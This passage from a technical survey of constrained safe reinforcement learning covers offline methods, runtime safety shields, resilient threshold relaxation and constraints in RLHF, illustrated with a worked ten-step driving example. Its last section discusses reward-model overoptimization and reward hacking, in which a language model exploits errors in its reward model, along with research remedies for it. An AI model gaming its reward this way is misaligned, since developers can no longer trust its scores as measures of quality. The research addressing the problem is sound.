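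CCPO takes the threshold as an input, which an estimator could supply. In the ten-step example, an agent with an estimate of 5 could add its margin of error and enter 6.36 after 100 readings and 5.14 after 10,000. Its share of fast steps would rise from 38 to 55 per cent without retraining. The agent would also need a margin for the network's own errors, and the experiments give only a rough idea of its size.

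Adapting to a new threshold is easier than adapting to a new cost function. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) addresses the harder case by separating the environment's dynamics from its rewards and costs, so that an agent can adapt quickly when the cost function changes.

### Learning from recorded data

CCPO has to act in the environment to learn. Much of the later work instead uses offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. This avoids constraint violations during training, but the agent can't test its predictions by acting. If no recorded driver in the example had a safety above 6, the agent would have to guess at a policy for a threshold of 8.

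One approach treats an episode as a sequence to complete. A network learns to predict the next action from the events so far and the totals the episode should reach. The user sets these totals at deployment. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in RCDT, a single policy for many cost thresholds.

Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, focus on actions that the data do not support. Their method, CCAC, learns which states and actions go with which constraint levels, then uses this relationship to restrain its value predictions and its policy.

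*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents CAPS, a method that learns several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost. In each state, CAPS picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy the current constraint. Switching between policies can produce intermediate behaviour that none of them has on its own. Suppose the agent in the ten-step example has only an all-slow and an all-fast policy, and checks at each step whether it can still reach a safety of 5. It has to go slow for the first five steps and can then go fast for the last five. Its safety is 5.5 in every episode and its reward is 7, compared with 7.43 for the policy that meets the threshold only on average.

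Offline methods often predict discounted totals, which distort the constraint by counting later steps less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, going fast for five steps and then slow for five has a discounted safety of 3.0, while the reverse order has 4.2, even though the undiscounted safety is 5.5 both times. *C2IQL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a model to reconstruct the undiscounted cost from the discounted one.

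The CAPS, CCAC and C2IQL papers all report better results than earlier methods on DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for safe reinforcement learning. The CAPS paper used 38 of the benchmark's tasks. Each paper made its own comparisons, so the results don't show which of the three methods is best.

Two papers make the remaining safety budget part of the plan. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, first identify the situations from which the agent can still stay within its budget, then maximise reward within that set. This avoids the instability of alternating between policy and multiplier updates. They report that their method matches or beats leading methods on standard benchmarks and on a real-world ship navigation task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion For Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a diffusion model, which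 generates whole plans by gradually refining random noise. Among the plans the budget allows, the reward determines which are likely. Their planner is meant for budgets that change between episodes or within one.

All these methods take the threshold as an input. They learn to respond correctly to it but do not check whether the threshold itself is right.

### Limiting each action at run time

A shield is a filter between a policy and the environment that replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes one that turns a budget for the whole episode into a changing limit on each action. He calls it the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, or CPSS. The user supplies the budget, and the shield computes the limit:

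limit on the next action's cost = (budget left / steps left) · g.

The factor g is between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. If the cost of the policy's proposed action exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with a safer action.

In the ten-step example, a fast step has a cost of 0.8 (1 minus its safety of 0.2), a slow step has a cost of 0.1, and a threshold of 5 leaves a budget of 5. Suppose the policy always proposes going fast, and g is 1. The first limit is 5/10 = 0.5, so the shield makes the agent go slow. Slow steps use little of the budget, so the limit rises to 0.54, 0.60, 0.67, 0.77 and, at the sixth step, 0.90. From then on the shield lets the agent go fast. The agent again takes five slow steps followed by five fast ones, for a safety of 5.5 and a reward of 7. With g = 0.8, it has to go slow for six steps, and its reward is 6.4.

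Tomashevskiy describes the shield as lenient early in an episode and stricter once costs have accumulated, but his rule implies the opposite when g is constant. Each action the shield allows has a cost no greater than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the share left for each later step stays the same or grows. The limit tightens only if g falls or no available action satisfies it.

The shield can't work without such an action. If g is below 0.2 at the first step of the example, the limit is below 0.1 and even going slow exceeds it. Tomashevskiy assumes that a permitted action always exists. His theorem on total cost also requires the limits to add up to no more than the budget. In the example they add up to 8.2 and the budget is 5, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent still stays within the budget because no action may cost more than what is left. This holds in every episode,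 provided that the cost estimates are correct.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks: merging, highway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. Each had four levels of change in traffic conditions. Tomashevskiy trained the policy with DQN, a standard deep-learning algorithm, and ran it with and without the shield. Averaged over all tasks and levels, the shield reduced the collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The reduction was 84 per cent at the intersection and 96 per cent on the racetrack, with the other two tasks in between.

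The shield helped much less in the merging task under the most changeable conditions, where the collision rate was 2.5 per cent without it and 2.0 per cent with it. These figures may be unreliable, because the tables of collision rates and near-misses contain identical values for the shielded policy, including the standard deviations, at the two most changeable levels of that task. The two quantities measure different things, so one table may contain a copying error.

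The only baseline is the policy without a shield. The experiments therefore show that filtering actions reduces collisions, but not that a changing limit works better than a fixed one. Tomashevskiy also doesn't report rewards, so we don't know how much the shield reduces them.

*ProSh* (2025) also tracks a budget at run time, but it can mix the proposed policy with the safest known action instead of replacing an action. The cost has to stay within this budget only on average. A theorem guarantees that the expected cost stays within the budget, up to a small error, if the agent's estimates of the lowest achievable cost are accurate. Protection in each episode requires the stricter rule.

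### Thresholds that express a choice

A robot can learn a speed limit or the grip of a road from more data, but not how much of its working time it should spend monitoring each of three rooms, because that depends on what its owner wants. The owner may also ask for more than the robot can do.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from a provisional threshold and allow the agent to relax it at a cost. The user chooses a function h(δ), the cost of lowering the threshold by δ, in the same units as reward. The agent then solves

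maximise V_r(π) − h(δ) over π and δ, subject to V_g(π) ≥ α − δ.

The best relaxation δ is the one at which relaxing slightly more would add as much penalty as reward. The multiplier λ is the reward gained per unit of relaxation, so this happens when h′(δ) = λ. Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium, an idea they took from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which applies it to machine learning more generally.

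In the ten-step example with α = 5, let the cost of relaxing the threshold by δ be h(δ) = cδ². The multiplier is 6/7, so setting h′(δ) equal to it gives 2cδ = 6/7, and the agent relaxes the threshold by δ = 3/(7c). The agent never lowers the threshold below 2, because the constraint stops binding there.

| c | Final threshold | Reward | Cost of relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.96 | 7.47 | 0.02 |
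| 1 | 4.57 | 7.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2.86 | 9.27 | 0.92 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 10 | 0.27 |

The method also works when no policy can meet the provisional threshold. In the example, a threshold of 9.5 is impossible to meet, so an ordinary constrained algorithm has no solution. With c = 1, the agent relaxes the threshold to exactly 9 and always goes slow. With c = 0.2, it relaxes the threshold to 7.36 and earns 5.41.

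A quadratic cost relaxes every threshold that limits the reward, at least slightly, because the first small relaxation adds almost no cost. With a constant cost per unit of relaxation, the threshold in the example stays at 5 if that cost is above 6/7 and drops straight to 2 if it is lower. The user therefore has to choose the shape of the cost function as well as its size.

Ding and colleagues find the equilibrium by adding a third update to primal-dual learning, which already adjusts the policy and the multiplier. The new update relaxes the threshold further while the multiplier exceeds the marginal cost, and tightens it when the multiplier is lower. They prove that average errors shrink as 1/√T over T updates. A second version also moves its latest policy, not just the average, towards the solution. Relaxing the threshold makes the Slater condition easier to satisfy, because the condition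 then only requires some policy to exceed the relaxed threshold. Ding and colleagues leave learning from samples to future work.

Their experiments are small. On a random CMDP with 20 states and five actions, both versions converged, except that the first kept oscillating when the penalty for relaxing the constraints was very small. In a monitoring task, a robot had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third. The researchers deliberately set the minimums too high. The robot never monitored the third area under an algorithm without relaxation, but it divided its time among all three under the resilient one.

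The user still effectively chooses the threshold by choosing c, since any final threshold between 2 and 5 in the example corresponds to some value of c. But unlike a threshold set directly, one set through c changes when the rewards change. If a slow step earns only 0.1, the multiplier rises to 9/7 and the agent with c = 1 relaxes the threshold by 0.64 instead of 0.43. This adjustment makes sense for a preference about how to divide time, but not for the safe dose of a drug, which stays the same when the benefits of a higher dose grow.

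### Thresholds in language-model training

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is imperfect, so beyond some point, answers get worse as their scores rise, which is called overoptimization. The point where it begins is an unknown threshold that developers can estimate from data.

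Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues estimated such thresholds in an early experiment, first published in 2023 and reported in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, using two scores as rewards. One, METEOR, measures how much a reply's words and phrasing overlap with those of a reference reply. The other measures whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking or informing. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and diversity.

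The researchers first trained models to maximise one score at a time and plotted quality against that score. As the score increased, quality rose to a peak and then fell. They call the score at the peak the proxy point. The two scores are correlated, so raising one affects the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores and took its highest point, which differed from the two separate peaks.

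Moskovitz and colleagues then used these proxy points as thresholds. In the best-performing version, the model's scores had to match both thresholds exactly while the model stayed as close as possible to the original GPT-2. Training raised or lowered a multiplier for each score until they matched. This version ended training with higher quality than ordinary RLHF with fixed weights, even though both methods had ten preliminary runs for tuning, and it remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that maximised the scores but capped them at the proxy points did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

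Setting the thresholds 10 per cent too high or too low reduced quality. A threshold that is too low keeps the model from reaching its best performance, while one that is too high causes the overoptimization that the constraint was meant to prevent. A cautious choice is therefore harder than in the earlier examples, where a higher threshold was always safer.

Finding the proxy points took many training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues tried searching for them within a single run. The algorithm keeps a small set of threshold pairs, trains the model to reach each pair, measures quality there, and moves the set towards better pairs. This achieved good quality with much less computation, though some runs stopped at a local peak. The range of reachable scores was also narrow, so the initial set may already have contained a good pair. Every version needs some access to the true measure of quality,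 which would be expensive to get from human raters.

Later work addresses the same problem, mostly with different methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the constrained method with a language model as the reward model. The researchers repeated the search for the proxy point several times and used the most conservative result. This is a simple form of pessimism about an estimated threshold, but it has no stated probability of being right.

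*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the scores instead of limiting them. It trains the reward model to give low scores to the answers that a policy would pick for their high scores, while still predicting the recorded human preferences. If this succeeds, the language model gains less reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, and nobody has to estimate where to stop. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes other remedies, including stronger penalties for departing from the original model, bounds on the reward signal, and indicators that stop training before quality collapses. Such an indicator serves the same purpose as a proxy point, but it detects the decline during training rather than predicting it in advance.

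Other recent work uses constraints to balance several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and takes the thresholds as given. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adjusts a multiplier for each constrained score and aims to make the latest policy converge, not just the average policy. Its Lagrangian has no threshold term, so each threshold is effectively zero. To enforce a different threshold, the developer has to subtract it from the score first.

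Some methods start from a constraint but fix the Lagrange multiplier λ by hand. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this to make a model's reasoning more concise, and *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does it to train models to use corrected facts supplied in the prompt. Both papers derive their reward from a Lagrangian and point out that, once λ is fixed, the term containing the threshold is constant and doesn't affect the best policy.

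A developer who fixes the multiplier chooses a trade-off between reward and safety instead of a threshold. In the ten-step example, the agent always goes fast when the multiplier is below 6/7 and always goes slow when it is above 6/7, whatever the threshold. A language model's behavior usually changes more gradually with the multiplier, but the developer can only find out whether the model meets a particular threshold by measuring its score after training.
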